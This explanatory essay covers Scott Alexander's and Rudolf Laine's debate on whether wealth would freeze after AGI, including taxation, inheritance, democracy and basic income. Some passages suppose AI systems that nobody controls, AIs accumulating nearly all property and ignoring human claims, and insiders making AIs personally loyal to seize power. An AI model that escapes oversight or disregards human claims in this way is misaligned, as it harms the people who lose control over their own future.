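# Scott Alexander on who would own the economy after artificial general intelligence

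## The argument that AI would freeze the distribution of wealth

In January 2025 Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and writer, published *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World...* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The essay is about who would own the economy after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people are now paid to do. Alexander uses "the Singularity" to mean the period when AI passes human ability and the economy grows at unprecedented speed. He was answering another blogger, who had argued a few weeks earlier that if humanity survives the Singularity, the people who are rich when it starts will permanently remain the richest. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) released an audio version on 26 January.

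The full title adapts a remark by the literary critic Fredric Jameson, that people find the end of the world easier to picture than the end of capitalism. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2024), in *Post-Capitalist Pessimism*, dates the remark to 2003 and ties it to a mood in which people saw capitalism as both destructive and impossible to undo. Alexander takes the remark more literally. He thinks AI might end the world, but he also wants to consider the chance that it ends capitalism instead. He asks why the prediction of permanent inequality might fail, how people could stop it from coming true, and how a smart person could get into the owning class if it comes true.

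### Laine's essay

The prediction came from L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that Rudolf Laine posted under that pen name on 28 December. By "capital" Laine means the things people use to produce other things, such as factories, data centres and software, and also the money that can buy them. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI does nearly all paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, so that wages lose their value. Laine calls this labour-replacing AI. The tasks include founding companies: an investment fund could put its money straight into hundreds of start-ups run by AIs, without looking for a human founder.
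2. Money then buys talent directly, which it does badly today.
3. States lose their reason to invest in their citizens, because neither the economy nor the army depends on them any more.
4. Nothing else is likely to level fortunes. Laine relies here on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which traces the large reductions of the past to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and plague.
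5. So whoever holds significant capital when labour-replacing AI arrives keeps the lead permanently.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about talent, because talent is how people without money have usually beaten people with it. Laine's example is the rocket company Blue Origin, which Jeff Bezos started two years before SpaceX was founded but which is now far behind it. One reader replied that SpaceX was never the poorer of the two, which would undermine the example but not Laine's reasons. Those are that rich people struggle to recognise talent in fields where they have none, that talented people are scarce, and that they often care more about a mission than a salary. AI removes all three obstacles. Anyone who can pay for the chips can run another copy of the best AI researcher, and the copy will not turn down dull work.

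Laine argues that states' incentives over the last two centuries were unusual. A government that wanted a strong country needed skilled workers, a middle class with money to spend, and enough freedom for science to flourish. It also had to worry about strikes and mutinies. Feudal lords, by contrast, did well by taking as much as they could from illiterate peasants. Laine does not expect a return to that after labour-replacing AI, because people would have little left to take and would be irrelevant. He thinks democracy is the best protection against this, but notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy, and that humane states may have to compete with states that spend less on their people.

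The appeal to history is harder to assess. The historical record covers economies that needed workers, and it offers little evidence about taxes on capital in a world where nobody earns a wage. Laine also allows for an exception if AI gives some new political movement an unprecedented boost. But automation strengthens his case in one respect. The Black Death reduced inequality in Europe largely by making workers scarce, which raised their pay, and a plague couldn't do that if labour had no market value.

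There is also a way for the first premise to fail even if AI becomes extremely productive. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives an example in which people get satisfaction from goods made by capital, K, and from human labour, L, according to

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

In this example, capital alone can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and labour can add at most 1. But prices follow the value of one more unit, which falls sharply for goods people already have in abundance. Spending on capital's goods is proportional to 10K·e^(−K), and spending on labour to L·e^(−L). With L held at 1, labour receives about 9% of all spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and about 99% when K is 10. So workers' share could rise as capital grows, if people still want something only a person can supply. Laine's assumption rules out any such demand, and it is as much about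 what buyers will accept as a substitute as about what AI can do.

If the premises hold, Laine's best case is a richer, more unequal and very static version of Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives well, but only local ambitions remain, and anyone important owes their position to something that happened before AGI, such as having an uncle who worked at OpenAI. In a worse case, AI trillionaires lead a permanent aristocracy and nobody can check their power. In the worst case, humanity dies out, possibly slowly, because money and power keep flowing towards AI and away from what people need.

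Laine later included a modified version of the essay in a longer series, *The Intelligence Curse*. The name refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live off oil or minerals to neglect citizens whose work and taxes they don't need. That idea is closer to what he says was his main subject all along, humanity's loss of leverage. When production depends less on people, institutions have less reason to care about them, and those who already hold power become harder to remove. In a note at the top of the original essay, Laine complains that many readers took "capital" to mean only money, or thought his main worry was inequality between people.

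### Alexander's version and the arithmetic of frozen shares

Alexander's summary leans towards the reading that Laine objects to. He covers the incentives of states but presents the argument mainly as one about wealth inequality, and he adds a mechanism that Laine's essay lacks. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that wealth will freeze because everyone will have access to about equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same rate of return.

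If everyone's wealth grows by the same factor, each person's share of the total stays the same, and anyone who starts with nothing still has nothing. Suppose one person starts with $10,000 and another with $1 billion, and the Singularity multiplies both fortunes by 100. They now have $1 million and $100 billion. The first person is far better off than before, but the second is still 100,000 times richer, and the gap between them in dollars has grown a hundredfold.

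Alexander adds that inequality may grow sharply just before the freeze, for instance if shares in AI companies rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else, and that the winners might stay rich forever if AI cures ageing. Paul Christiano described a similar lasting effect before either essay, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, which Laine cites as related work. He wrote that who holds resources shortly after human-level AI arrives could matter for a very long time, whereas who was rich a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on the world today.

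Alexander first wrote that the distribution of *income* would stay roughly fixed. A reader objected that this could only be true among people who own assets, since the gap between them and former workers would grow, and Alexander changed the word to "wealth". The correction matters because, once wages disappear, income would depend on ownership, which is much more unequal than income is today. A nurse with no savings might earn $60,000 a year, the same amount a retired investor draws from $1 million. If AI takes the nurse's job and raises the return on capital from 6% to 30%, the nurse earns nothing and the investor earns $300,000, even though nobody's share of wealth has changed yet.

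*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay that Philip Trammell wrote with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel at the end of 2025, estimates how much more unequal incomes would become under full automation. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If everyone's wealth were in the same index fund, full automation would therefore raise the income figure to about 0.75. But poorer households hold much of their wealth as ordinary houses, which contribute nothing to an AI economy, while the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the bottom half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income figure might settle around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. On these numbers, a freeze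 in the distribution of wealth would come with a very large rise in income inequality.

### Would everyone earn the same return?

Trammell and Patel write that the distribution of wealth would stay fixed only if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. Alexander's AI advisers would help only with equalizing returns, and perhaps not fully, since an investor with a larger budget can buy more advice.

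The effect of saving is the easiest to check. If capital earns a return r and its owner reinvests a fraction s of it, the fortune grows at the rate s × r. At a return of 30%, a person who reinvests everything grows their fortune at 30% a year, and a person who reinvests 90% grows theirs at 27%. If they start with equal fortunes, after 50 years of continuous compounding the first is e^(0.03 × 50), or about 4.5, times as rich as the second (about 3.2 times with annual compounding). After 200 years of continuous compounding, the first is about 400 times as rich.

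The same calculation shows that differences in saving could reverse initial gaps in wealth as well as widen them. Someone with $10,000 who reinvested all their returns would overtake a billionaire who spent a tenth of theirs, although this would take about 384 years and the saver would need something else to live on in the meantime. Trammell and Patel don't expect this to be the usual pattern, because the rich have historically saved more than the poor.

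Trammell and Patel also expect the rich to earn more on what they save. Much of an economy's growth happens in young private companies, which ordinary savers can't buy into, and the private share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Differences in return add up even faster than differences in saving. With everything reinvested, a 30% return produces about 12 times as much as a 25% return over 50 years. Willingness to take risks matters too, since a fortune invested too cautiously falls behind and one invested too boldly is eventually lost. So they predict that nearly everything would end up with those who start rich, save the most and invest for the longest run. Wealth would then keep concentrating rather than freeze, and most of the people who owned something at the start would see their share shrink towards zero.

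The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without strong redistribution or a shock such as a war. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise, which corrects the concentration. Robots that can use the hammers remove the correction. For that to happen, every job must have a machine alternative that buyers find close enough, which is the assumption at issue in Forethought's example.

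In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz spells out the argument's unstated assumptions, including a working human government that can collect taxes, and agrees that the conclusion follows from them. But he suspects that if AIs and robots are multiplying without limit and can replace human labour perfectly, the division of wealth among humans may not be the main thing to worry about.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had given a reason for that suspicion in May 2024, before Laine or Alexander wrote. Landowning aristocrats became minor players within 100 to 200 years of the start of the Industrial Revolution, often without any violence, even though they had begun with most of the capital and control of politics, and industry needed enormous investment. The valuable kind of capital had changed from land to factories and railways, and the people who built those had started with far less.

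Buying a share of everything would not necessarily have saved the landowners. An index fund holds companies that already exist, while in an upheaval most of the growth goes to new ones, and founders who need little outside money keep most of the gains. Millidge adds that even small losses compound. If the old owners lose 1% of the value to newcomers in each round of growth, they have half of the total left after 69 rounds. He thinks they have historically kept less than half of the value, and if they kept exactly half in each round, they would have 3% left after five. He says fast growth shortens a round but doesn't say how long one lasts, and he expects the whole transition to take decades or centuries.

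Millidge and Trammell both observe that the fastest growth happens in new firms that most investors can't reach, but they disagree about who will benefit from it. The industrialists of the nineteenth century succeeded partly because few people had their skills. Under Laine's premises, no human newcomer would have that advantage, since anyone with money could buy the same skills. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the turnover of fortunes to stop once entrepreneurs are a form of capital that owners can leave to their heirs. In Millidge's account, the newcomers are mostly AIs that act independently and build up their own capital. His historical parallel is therefore evidence against a permanent human aristocracy only if AIs can keep some of what they earn, in which case poor humans would fall behind the AIs along with rich ones.

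## Whether governments, AI systems or inheritance would level fortunes

Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten lists eight reasons to doubt that the people who are rich when AGI arrives will stay on top forever. Five of them concern whether great fortunes would last. AI might kill everyone, a benevolent AI might level wealth, governments might tax it, or heirs might divide it. Finally, people who save part of a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, might become so much richer than people born later that the main gap is between old and young. Alexander calls taxation "pretty likely". He is not optimistic about benevolent AI, doubts that heirs will matter much, and gives no odds for extinction or the gap between old and young.

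### Extinction and benevolent AI

Alexander lists human extinction first, though it would level wealth only in the sense that nobody would be left to own any. He does so partly to complain that few people seem to consider extinction a deeper problem than inequality. In the rest of his list, he assumes that people survive and that AI systems do more or less what someone intended.

In the benevolent scenario, the first superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) rule well. They might level wealth at once, or let the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two so that they don't feel robbed. Alexander questions who would build such an AI, since it would have to act on its own moral judgment, and companies and governments always have a reason to make their AIs obey them. Even a selfless company might hesitate, because nobody can be sure that an AI's values are right, and people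 may want an off switch in case they aren't. Alexander thinks most versions of the scenario require an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent mind would find compelling, whatever its makers wanted.

One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that if AIs follow orders, even powerful people might give up control to avoid a winner-take-all fight over who gives those orders. Rivals who would never accept each other's AI might accept one that obeys neither of them. This is a plausible route to an AI with its own values, although the rivals would presumably try to write protection for their own property into those values. Another commenter noted that plenty of people have wanted to abolish money, and asked why an obedient AI wouldn't listen to them. It might if they were in charge, so an AI that only follows orders could still level wealth on behalf of a government.

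### Taxing the return on capital

Alexander expects voters to become less tolerant of great wealth. They may oppose wealth taxes while the economy still needs capitalists, but he doubts they would be as generous to immortal plutocrats who do no work. They would need a working democracy to act on this. He thinks they might have one if governments take control of AI systems early, or if power is spread among so many companies and institutions that no coalition can overthrow the state. Then, he writes, a tax high enough to push the rate of return on capital (r) below the growth rate of the economy (g) would eventually produce "universal equality".

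The comparison of r, the return on capital, with g, the economy's growth rate, comes from Piketty. Mankiw (2014), in *Why Inheritance Is Not a Problem*, describes Piketty's forecast as a combination of slow growth and high returns. After the Singularity, however, growth would not be slow. If all income comes from capital and people save all of it, the economy grows at the rate of return on capital. So r equals g before tax, and any tax puts the after-tax return below g.

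Alexander doesn't derive the claim about equality, but a simple calculation, which is not his, can test it. Suppose that everyone earns the same return r, that the government taxes returns at a rate t and shares the revenue equally, and that everyone saves everything. A person with wealth w gains (1 − t)·r·w from their own capital. They also receive t·r·a, where a is average wealth. The average itself grows at r, because the tax only moves money around. If x is the person's wealth as a multiple of the average, then x changes at the rate

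(1 − t)·r·x + t·r − r·x = t·r·(1 − x).

So the gap between each person's wealth and the average, as a multiple of the average, shrinks at t × r a year. With a 30% return and a 10% tax, this is 3% a year, which halves the gap in about 23 years. Someone with 1,000 times the average has about 500 times the average after 23 years, and about twice the average after 230. Someone who starts with nothing reaches half the average in 23 years. The gaps in dollars grow at 27% a year, but they matter less and less because average wealth grows at 30%.

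One commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a tax on investment income can take as much as a tax on wealth. If a fortune earns 10% a year, a 10% tax on that income takes the same amount as a 1% wealth tax. In the example above, the equivalent wealth tax is 3%, and relative gaps close at the same rate.

The result depends on what people do with the payments:

| Use of the payments | Growth of average wealth | Time for relative gaps to halve |
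|---|---|---|
| All saved | 30% a year | 23 years |
| Half saved | 28.5% a year | 46 years |
| All spent | 27% a year | Never |

If people spend all of the payments, growth falls to 27%, the same as the after-tax return. A higher tax rate would lower both by the same amount, so shares of wealth would still not change. Consumption becomes more equal, because owners and non-owners receive and spend the same payment. The government could also keep the revenue and invest it. Private fortunes would then stay in the same proportion to one another, but their combined share of all wealth would fall to half after 23 years and a quarter after 46. Whether that made people equal would depend on who controlled the government.

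The tax would also have to offset any higher return on large fortunes, and Trammell and Patel expect the rich to earn more on their capital. If a billionaire earns 35% while the economy grows at 30%, a 10% tax on that return leaves the billionaire with 31.5%, and the fortune's share of the total keeps rising. The tax rate would have to exceed about 14% for the share to fall. Alexander's claim is therefore right if the tax is high enough and people save most of the revenue. A generous basic income that people live on could leave ownership as concentrated as before.

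A commenter also raised the problem of competition between countries, which Laine's essay had already suggested. If one country taxes capital and another lets it compound, the second may end up richer and stronger. Alexander replied that wealthy people might all move to the low-tax country, but that this would matter less than it does today because nobody would need them. The commenter answered that the worry was about growth, since harsher states would build up industry and weapons faster and, even without a war, could demand most of whatever there was to divide.

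The tax calculation narrows this objection, because a tax doesn't slow growth if people save the proceeds. If they spend them, the taxing country grows at 27% instead of 30%, and after 50 years a rival that started at the same size is about 4.5 times as large. Alexander's reply also seems incomplete. The economy may not need wealthy people, but it needs their capital, and they could leave with some of it.

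### Heirs and generations

Inheritance has often broken up fortunes without government help. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, each grandchild gets a sixteenth of the fortune. Alexander writes that this works best when families are large and returns are low. With continuous compounding, splitting a fortune among four heirs every 30 years offsets growth of about 4.6% a year (ln(4)/30 ≈ 0.046). At a 30% return, the fortune grows about 8,100-fold in those 30 years, so each heir receives about 2,000 times what the parent started with.

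But high returns don't protect a family's share of total wealth, because in a frozen economy everyone's capital grows at 30%. If most people leave one heir each and a tycoon with 10,000 times the average leaves four, each of the four has 2,500 times the average, and after about 200 years the descendants are close to ordinary. If everyone has four heirs, though, the proportions between families don't change. Marriage also slows the dilution. When two equally rich heirs marry and have four children, each child gets half as much as either parent had, which offsets growth of only 2.3% a year.

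Technology could speed up or prevent the division of fortunes through inheritance. Alexander suggests that artificial wombs and robot nannies might let someone have thousands or even millions of children. He still expects the problem to remain, because some plutocrats wouldn't split their fortunes, and those fortunes would then be the largest left. A commenter added that in a society that ranks people by what they own, a family would lose status by dividing its estate among four children, so the rich would have a reason to have few. If AI cures ageing, the rich may not die and leave estates to divide.

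Trammell and Patel mention "prodigal sons" among the shocks that have historically reset fortunes, in a passage quoted in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. They think such shocks could disappear if AI lets people control the wealth they leave to their descendants. One of Alexander's readers doubted that good advice would be enough. The reader described a relative with bipolar disorder who can recognize good decisions but has trouble acting on them, and who more or less destroys everything they have built every five or ten years. At very high returns, the reader thought, lapses like these would be the main cause of differences in wealth. A trust that heirs can't touch would protect them from their own decisions better than an adviser could.

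Alexander thinks the lead that people alive before the Singularity would have over those born later might matter more than the gap between today's rich and poor. He imagines a return of about 1,000-fold a year in the first few years of the Singularity and a UBI of $50,000. Someone who owns almost nothing but invests half of that UBI has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spends it all has only the next $50,000. A billionaire would have $1 trillion by then, but most people would never meet one. After 1,000 years, there might be perhaps 8 billion people who were alive before the Singularity and 92 billion born since, and the older group would have had centuries to compound their savings.

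At that rate of return, timing matters more than almost any initial fortune. Money that grows 1,000-fold a year turns $25,000 into $1 billion in about eighteen months, so a person who invested $25,000 at the start would by then be level with someone just investing $1 billion. A billionaire who also invested on the first day would still be 40,000 times richer, so this growth does not level the original fortunes.

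Such returns could hardly last. One commenter applied them to housing in San Francisco, which built about 5,000 homes in a recent peak year. If construction grew a thousandfold each year, the city would build 5 million homes in the first year and 5 billion in the second. Another noted that the speed of light eventually limits growth to the cube of elapsed time, because the volume of space within reach grows no faster than that. After 1,000 years, cubic growth is only about 0.3% a year.

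If the 1,000-fold returns last three years and then drop to 5%, there would be only one large gap between generations, separating people who invested at the start from those who began saving after the boom. The early investors' money would have grown a billionfold by the end of the third year, and later savers would never catch up if both groups reinvested at the same rate. Among those later savers, an eighteen-month head start would be worth less than 8%. People born just after the boom would be much closer in wealth to those born centuries later than to their own parents.

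Even moderate returns can concentrate wealth among the oldest people. Lecture notes from Queen's University (2015) show that if income rises exponentially with age and the number of people falls exponentially with age, incomes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few people at the top have a large part of the total. The same formula applies to wealth. Suppose nobody dies, the population grows 2% a year, and each person's wealth relative to a newcomer's rises 1% with every year of age. The oldest 1% would then hold 10% of all wealth. At 1.8%, they would hold about 63%, and at 2% or more, their share would keep rising towards 100% as the society ages.

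Much of this depends on a basic income that stays at $50,000 while the economy grows enormously. If the payment were a fixed share of the return on capital, as in the tax calculation, it would grow too. With a stable population and a 10% tax on a 30% return, a newborn whose payments were all saved would reach half the average wealth by age 23. Population growth would make this harder, and Alexander accepts that someone would have to limit how many children could claim the payment. A commenter suggested giving each person alive at the Singularity one payment to share with all their descendants, so that people with very large families would bear the cost themselves.

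### Whether democracy would outlast the need for citizens

Alexander is confident in taxation mostly because he is confident that voters will still be able to impose it. Laine had argued that states look after their citizens largely because they need them, but some of Alexander's readers thought this argument was weaker than it seemed.

One commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that the forces that start something needn't be the ones that keep it going. Research on civil wars, for instance, has found that many factors associated with their outbreak don't predict when they end. So even if a prosperous middle class created democracy, democracy needn't disappear when that class loses its economic power, and the commenter asked what mechanism would make it disappear. Alexander answered that he had expected existing democracies to continue only "for a while". He wrote that elites would always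 like to subvert democracy and may succeed unless some force holds them in check.

Another reader argued that individuals inside governments and AI companies would have the motive and opportunity to make the AIs loyal to themselves personally. They would be hard to deter, because anyone who succeeded would outgun whoever was meant to punish them. The reader also argued that ruling parties allow elections mostly because cancelling them would provoke a revolt backed by the army. A party whose army consisted of AIs under its control wouldn't have to fear such a revolt. The reader concluded that AI makes absolute monarchy "a powerful attractor".

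This argument is stronger than a general appeal to elite self-interest because it requires only a small group to act and doesn't depend on the public becoming poor or apathetic. But it assumes that someone could gain control of enough AIs before rivals noticed. That would be difficult in Alexander's scenario, where many companies and institutions compete, and he seems to rely on that difficulty when he calls taxation likely.

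Readers also disagreed about whether politics can reduce inequality without a catastrophe. One cited the welfare state and the American civil rights movement as evidence that it can. Another replied that *The Great Leveler*, the history Laine relied on, attributes the welfare state to the two world wars, and doubted that the civil rights movement had changed the distribution of wealth much. If the book is right about the welfare state, that example is poor evidence about a future in which governments need neither soldiers nor workers.

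### Revolt, and people nobody needs

If voting fails, people might still rebel. One commenter thought rebellion had been hopeless since roughly the age of flintlock rifles, because no crowd can beat an air force, and pointed to the roughly $350 drones that armies use in Ukraine. Others named revolutions that had succeeded. The commenter conceded the point and found three against governments with air forces, in Cuba, Nicaragua and Iran. Readers added Romania in 1989, Tunisia, Egypt, and Syria only weeks earlier.

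The examples are less reassuring than their number suggests. In Iran, the commenter noted, the air force sided with the rebels, and in Romania, Tunisia and Egypt the army also stopped protecting the ruler. Soldiers can change sides or refuse to fire, but drones that obey one person can't be counted on to do either. Several readers predicted that the owners' human guards would turn on them, as Rome's Praetorian Guard turned on emperors, but that would help only if the owners still needed human guards.

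The threat of revolt might be enough to win some redistribution. One reader suggested that plutocrats would happily triple the UBI to lower their risk of assassination. In a very rich economy, this would cost them little. But surveillance could weaken that threat, since an AI that watched everyone all the time might stop a conspiracy before it began.

Commenters also debated whether owners would tolerate people they didn't need. One argued that the lower classes would become "nothing but a liability". Another thought that killing them would be unnecessary, because large payments for voluntary sterilization, along with propaganda against having children, could have the same result over many generations. The reply was that most people are not murderers, that owners would gain nothing from killing them in a society with plenty for everyone, and that working people today don't kill the long-term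 unemployed, even though they don't need them.

That reply is convincing about deliberate killing but less so about neglect, which requires no hostility. Another reader wrote that the old fear of being exploited has given way to a fear of being ignored. People who are ignored can't strike as exploited workers can, because they have nothing to withhold.

### Why would property law survive?

Ben Thompson, the technology analyst who writes Stratechery, finds it implausible that AI would become capable of doing everything yet remain under human control and subject to property law as people understood it in 2025. He thinks an AI that nobody controls is more realistic. If abundance does arrive, he expects people's ideas about property to change considerably.

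Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if AIs can own property, they will end up with nearly all of it, because whatever AIs direct will earn the best returns. If they can't, they will struggle to do business, and the property system may stop working. He also doubts that AIs would keep respecting human claims once humans had wealth but no power, since groups in that position have often lost their property while everyone else's rights stayed intact.

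Alexander had already responded to a version of this objection in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. A reader asked why the people who control AI would feel free to ignore an elected government but obliged to respect someone's bank balance. Alexander agreed that a single controller could do whatever they wanted. If there were many controllers, he thought the question would be why people respect property today, when 51% of them could gang up and take everything from the rest. He referred the reader to an essay on this by the economist David Friedman.

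The reader objected that Friedman's explanation assumes people gain from trade and lose from fighting, and neither is necessarily true between someone with an army of AIs and someone without one. The reader also argued that people respect property less reliably than Alexander implied, citing the 1969 Montreal police strike, when order broke down immediately.

The objection is a problem for Laine's prediction as well as for Alexander's hopes. If courts and elected governments keep their power, voters can tax the owners of capital. If these institutions lose their power, nothing obvious protects small owners' property. A permanent hierarchy with secure property for everyone needs institutions that are strong enough to enforce every claim to wealth but unable or unwilling to tax it. Such a state could exist. Many countries today protect property and tax wealth lightly, but their governments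 still depend on people who work.

The reader thought it more likely that a hundred or so controllers of AI would honour contracts with one another but not with anyone else. Each controller's share of the wealth could then stay fixed, while an ordinary saver's index fund would be worth whatever the controllers chose to pay on it.

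## What life would be like for people without capital

If great fortunes last, people without capital might lack things they need, have plenty but far less than others, or live comfortably with no say in what happens to them. A generous basic income would fix the first problem but might not fix the other two.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives three reasons why inequality might matter little even if it persists: people will settle space, goods will be so plentiful that there is hardly anything left to buy, and many people may move into virtual worlds. These reasons are mostly about having less than others. They depend on everyone already having enough to live on, and they have little to do with power.

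### Space, abundance and virtual worlds

The galaxy has about 400 billion stars and the world has about 3,000 billionaires, or about 133 million stars per billionaire. Alexander imagines three ways of settling the stars. The rich might all move to one luxurious planet while people on a universal basic income settle others, so that by the year 10,000 the average person has never met anyone with a different level of wealth. Each rich person might instead rule a planet as an immortal god-king and compete for subjects by offering better living conditions. Or the rich might leave everyone else on Earth and fill the galaxy with their own descendants, or with people they design. Alexander expects little inequality among those descendants, who would soon make up nearly the whole human race.

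The last scenario could produce a low Gini coefficient without benefiting anyone on Earth. If 8 billion people on Earth owned nothing and 8 trillion descendants of plutocrats shared everything equally, the coefficient would be only about 0.001.

Poor people have bargaining power only in the scenario with competing god-kings, and only if the rich need colonists. Several readers doubted that they would. One thought it would be more efficient to send robots ahead to build everything, and compared the result to Solaria, a planet in Isaac Asimov's novels where about 20,000 people live on vast estates with thousands of robots each. Another suggested that plutocrats could send copies of their own uploaded minds. Travelling at a tenth of the speed of light between stars 10 light years apart, and stopping for 1,000 years at each to build new probes, the copies would cross the galaxy in about 10 million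 years. Other readers doubted that humans could survive such journeys, which would be another reason to send robots.

Envy today gives some support to Alexander's point about whom people meet. One commenter wrote that people on a modest wage don't much resent Elon Musk's billions but do resent a neighbour who gets ahead by cheating, so an equal payment to everyone might feel fair even in a society with trillionaires. A later commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that poverty hurts because the upper class dominates and humiliates those below it. That could happen to people who never met a plutocrat, if a plutocrat's decisions still governed their lives.

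Alexander accepts that some things would stay scarce even amid abundance, such as land on Earth and objects made before the Singularity, but he thinks unequal ownership of prestige goods is fairly harmless. A reader replied that the matter within reach is also finite, and that money would presumably buy a share of it. The owner could use that matter to run more AIs, and so have more influence over everyone's future, or to build a larger mind and have experiences that smaller minds can't. Another reader doubted that enlarging a brain would keep making its owner happier. A brain the size of a galaxy couldn't hold a single train of thought, because signals would take too long to cross it.

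That answers the point about larger minds better than the point about influence. A third reader gave the example of Alice, who wants to make every planet in the Milky Way like Earth, and Bob, who wants to leave them all untouched. No amount of production can satisfy both. If the outcome depends on wealth, people without it won't get the future they want, even if they live well.

Virtual worlds would avoid some of these conflicts, because Alice and Bob could each have a galaxy. Alexander suggests that a UBI might pay for enough computing power for people to design their own worlds, including ones where they are the richest person. Or the poor could share a simulation with no rich people in it, so the rich could show off their money only to each other. But whoever owns the machines that run a simulation can change it or turn it off. One commenter also noted that if neuroscience could stop people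 from feeling angry about inequality, governments and rich people could use it on everyone else. People's contentment would then be poor evidence that the arrangement was fair.

### What only people can provide

A commenter writing as an economist thought Laine's picture of a static society missed most of what people care about. Chess is still popular although computers play it far better, and people still race on foot although cars are faster. Parents and friends matter for reasons unrelated to productivity. The commenter added that AI needn't take over most of measured GDP, because GDP depends on prices, and the price of anything AI makes easily would fall almost to zero. The remaining GDP would come from things AI by definition can't supply, such as a haircut from a human. The same mechanism raises labour's share of spending in Forethought's example.

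Another reader replied that an AI able to do everything better than a person would also be a better friend. Few people would call their friendships perfect, and hundreds of millions already talk to AIs regularly. The reader thought human company would keep its value only if people agreed early on to endorse "real" relationships and resist the alternative. The economist answered that an AI could imitate a partner or a child but could not be one, and that people want the respect of actual humans. Many would refuse the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a perfectly convincing but unreal life. By the end the two mostly agreed that they differed over how much people would go on caring about roles only a human can fill.

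If the economist is right, people without capital could still have achievement, status and some social mobility. It is less clear whether they would have money. If they only cut one another's hair, the same money would circulate among them. To narrow the gap with the owners of capital, they would have to sell the owners something, and 3,000 billionaires would buy only a limited number of haircuts.

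### Why more wealth might not end poverty

Alexander writes that even a little redistribution might let the poor live like kings, but he links to what he calls a strong objection, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky doubts that a universal basic income would end poverty, because poverty still exists even though productivity has risen about 100-fold since peasant farming.

Being short of one essential is enough to make someone desperate, even if they have plenty of other things. Yudkowsky makes this point in answer to the usual argument that "poverty" in rich countries just means having less than the neighbours, since poor people there now own things that only merchants or nobles once had. He imagines a country, Anoxistan, where everyone can have a 1,000-square-metre apartment, good food and free transport, but breathable air is expensive. Its poorest citizens work 60-hour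 weeks for abusive bosses to earn enough oxygen, and parents take shallow breaths to leave more for their children. A full wardrobe doesn't help them, just as plentiful oxygen doesn't help a poor person on Earth.

Yudkowsky suspects some force keeps restoring this condition, though he admits he doesn't understand it. He guesses that rents in San Francisco would rise by about the amount of any universal basic income, and that towns that rely on fines for revenue would issue more of them. He still thinks a basic income might leave poor people somewhat better off.

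The economist on Astral Codex Ten thought Yudkowsky badly misunderstood poverty. Many people work 60-hour weeks under unpleasant bosses and have good lives, the economist argued, and many of the unhappy ones could leave but don't, for psychological reasons. Most of the world's poor are subsistence farmers or casual labourers who would be glad to have such a job. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay added that American working hours have fallen from about 2,000 a year in 1950 to about 1,760, which suggests that growth has been slowly reducing the kind of poverty Yudkowsky describes.

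These replies weaken Yudkowsky's test for poverty more than the parable behind it. Long working hours are a poor measure of poverty, and they would be useless after AGI, when nobody would be hiring. (Yudkowsky was writing about a world that had banned advanced AI.) But a household could still be desperate if everything became cheap except one thing it couldn't do without. Land is the obvious candidate, since AI can't make more of it on Earth. The economist's point about subsistence farmers is also worrying. If the worst-off people today are those no employer wants, AGI would put everyone without capital in that position, and they would depend entirely on what others gave them.

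### The permanent underclass and the moon

By the end of 2025, this fear had a name in Silicon Valley, the "permanent underclass". In *The New Yorker*, Kyle Chayka describes the phrase as an online joke that reflects a sincere fear. He compares the people it refers to with the lumpenproletariat of *The Communist Manifesto*, who have no place in the workforce. The phrase spread further in spring 2026, when a *New York Times* essay by Jasmine Sun went viral, as *AI's permanent underclass problem* discusses. According to a CuencaHighLife article, most economists and AI experts don't expect a permanent underclass, and producing one would be a policy choice.

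Around New Year 2026, Alexander wrote *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* for well-off people in technology who worried that they weren't rich enough. He argued that futures in which oligarchs capture everything are only a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and unlimited plenty, and that his readers would be fine even there. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander reasoned that their worst case there would be owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

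Alexander also argues that anyone able to change the world could become rich by getting people to pay them for doing it, or for not doing it. So if the next few years are the last chance to get rich, they are also the last chance to change the world, and he urges his readers to spend them on something better than selling business software. The same reasoning implies a bleak future in which even the owner of a moon could never change anything again.

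Many readers disliked the essay, and the following week Alexander restated it more plainly in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows 100-fold, roughly the growth he attributes to the Industrial Revolution, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. For people with no savings, he works out how much others would have to give. If total wealth is G times what it is now, 1/G of it equals everything people own today. Sharing that fraction equally would therefore give everyone today's average wealth, as long as the population didn't grow. The first row below applies the same formula to a much smaller boom.

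| Growth of the economy | $25,000 becomes | Share of wealth to redistribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | $30,000 | 83% |
| 100-fold | $2.5 million | 1% |
| 1,000,000-fold | $25 billion | 0.0001% |

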